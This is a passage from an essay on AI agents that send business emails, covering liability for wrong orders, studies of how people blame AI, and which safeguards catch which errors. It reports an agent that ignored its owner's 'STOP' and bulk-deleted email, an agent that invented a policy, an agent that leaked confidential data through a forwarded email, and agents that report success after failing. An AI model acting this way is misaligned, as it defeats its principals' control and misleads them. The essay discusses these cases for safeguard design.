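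A correction cascade could therefore matter legally as well as reveal that the sender is a machine. A supplier who has received three different quantities in one morning has reason to doubt all of them, and she would be unwise to pick the largest. Knowing only that an AI sent the order probably isn't reason enough to doubt the quantity, since agents get most orders right and the fact that they sometimes err doesn't show that this number is wrong. These are inferences from the rule rather than holdings in a case about an AI agent.

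The café may have the most trouble showing that it did not bear the risk. A bakery could argue that a business which lets an agent order unsupervised has accepted that the agent will sometimes order badly. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether people take on this risk simply by using an agent.

A firm that pays for its agent's mistake also cannot count on recovering the money from its suppliers. According to Stern and Greenwood, many providers of language models put a great deal of liability on the companies that build agents with them, in some cases without a cap. Li adds that there is often little record of what an agent did and why. In one of his hypothetical cases, an insurer's agent misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The insurer might have to explain the offer without being able to reconstruct how the agent arrived at it.

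### How much blame the AI absorbs

The researcher Madeleine Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash. A clerk who has to approve sixty AI drafts in a morning is in a similar position if one goes out with a wrong price.

Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found that blame can also shift from a person to an AI. They asked 113 students to chat by phone with a partner secretly working for the researchers. Some used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, an app that suggested replies. Each pair had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people for places in a lifeboat. In some conversations the partner cooperated, and in others the partner followed a script and kept disagreeing until time ran out.

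The students then divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages totaling 100. After a failed conversation, WhatsApp users gave their partner 83.5% on average, while Allo users gave their partner 64.0% and themselves 20.1%, leaving about 16% for the AI. A few students blamed the AI heavily, and its average share fell to 7.5% when Hohenstein and Jung trimmed the extreme answers. After a successful conversation, the AI got almost no credit.

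The partner never used any of Allo's suggestions, so these students were blaming the AI for messages it hadn't written. That makes the result more striking, but harder to apply to an email that an AI did write. Each group in the failed conversations had only 24 students after exclusions, and the two apps differed in more than their suggestions. The students were also arguing about a lifeboat, so a failed conversation had no business consequences, such as a wrong invoice.

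A later study, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025), suggests how an AI label might soften blame, though it did not measure responsibility. Participants imagined receiving a message from a friend called John after a community event, with or without a note that AI had helped write parts of it. In the main experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

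| John's message | No AI label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm when he thanked or apologised. It made no clear difference when he boasted or blamed, since the small increases could be due to chance. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether the message is kind or unkind.

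In a smaller experiment, they asked how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write each message, and calculated

score = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

An unlabelled apology scored 0.75, a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 in favour of a warm sender. With the AI label, the score was 0.50, a ratio of 1, so the apology was no evidence of warmth. If business readers react similarly, they will learn almost nothing from an AI agent's apology about whether its principal is sorry.

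The label also lowered ratings of John's competence, from 4.70 to 4.09 across all four messages. When participants explained why he had used AI, they mentioned laziness or trouble finding words far more often than bad character.

### Colleagues who send careless AI work

People seem less forgiving when a colleague passes on bad AI work. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", low-quality work generated by AI. Harvard Business Review's *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (2026) reports that 41% could recall a specific case that had affected their own work. About half of the recipients saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable afterwards, and 42% saw them as less trustworthy. If the 42% figure applies to everyone who recalled a case, about 17% of all workers surveyed (0.41 × 0.42)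 lost trust in a colleague this way.

Fortune (2025) reports that recipients spent almost two hours dealing with each case, which would annoy most people regardless of the cause. The survey didn't compare these cases with equally bad work that colleagues produced without AI, so it can't separate the penalty for using AI from the penalty for wasting the recipient's time. BetterUp also sells services to employers concerned about such problems. More than half of respondents admitted sending workslop themselves.

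The students in Hohenstein and Jung's study and these office workers were judging different conduct. The students' chat partners did nothing careless with the AI that the app supplied, whereas the office workers' colleagues chose to use AI and to send the result. Perhaps people blame a sender less when AI is involved if the sender couldn't have prevented the problem, and more if the sender should have checked. Neither study tests this, but it would explain why blaming the AI is a poor excuse for a manager who switched the agent on.

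### Which safeguard stops which error

A firm can have a person approve each email, have software check it against records, or limit how many follow-ups an agent may send. Each of these measures stops different errors.

| Error | Human approval | Check against records | Limit on follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a rival bidder | Yes, if the reviewer reads the draft | Only with a list of confidential names | No |
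| The agent's apology to Vembu | Yes | No | Yes, if a person must send retractions |
| Cursor's invented policy | Yes, if the reviewer knows the rules | Yes, if each policy must match a published one | No |
| A total that doesn't add up | Only if the reviewer adds it up | Yes | No |
| A price from an outdated list | Rarely | No, if the check uses the same list | No |
| A fourth contradictory order | Yes, if the reviewer sees the thread | Yes, if the order sheet is right | Yes |

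Approval covers the widest range of errors, but it takes staff time. Reviewing 1,000 emails a day at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. If a tenth of them state a price, a policy or something about another company, reviewing only those would take 50 minutes. The law firm Akerman recommends human sign-off for external messages and for anything irreversible or confidential.

The software has to enforce the approval step. Akerman's *Pandora's Bots* describes an AI safety executive who told her agent to wait for her approval before doing anything to her email. The agent began deleting messages in bulk anyway and ignored her when she typed "STOP". An agent that can save drafts but has no access to the send function can't skip approval.

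Record checks are best for names, order numbers and totals, where software can compare the draft with a database and hold back anything that doesn't match. They could also stop an invented freight charge if the software also blocks figures that have no record. Secrets need a separate filter on outgoing mail. In one experiment Akerman describes, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it, so telling an agent to keep a rival bid confidential may not be enough.

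A limit on follow-ups does not prevent the original error. A firm might let an agent send one correction per order and require a person to send any others. Without that person, the limit could do harm. If an agent correctly orders 14 loaves and then wrongly changes this to 40, it has used its one correction and cannot restore the right order. Reaching the limit should therefore alert somebody who can phone the bakery.

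When an error gets through, a named person should write the correction. Khadpe and colleagues' results suggest that an apology counts for more without an AI label, but leaving the label off is honest only if the person wrote the apology herself. She should also check what happened, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. A useful correction to the bakery would be short: "Please bake 14 loaves for Thursday and ignore this morning's other emails. Call me if you have already started." If the bakery hasn't accepted or acted on the wrong order, a quick correction may also spare the café a legal dispute.

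A correction would have been less help to the startup that emailed Vembu, because he had already read the other bidder's price. The founder could have phoned Vembu to ask him to keep it confidential and warned the other bidder, but only a check before the first email went out could have kept the bid secret.
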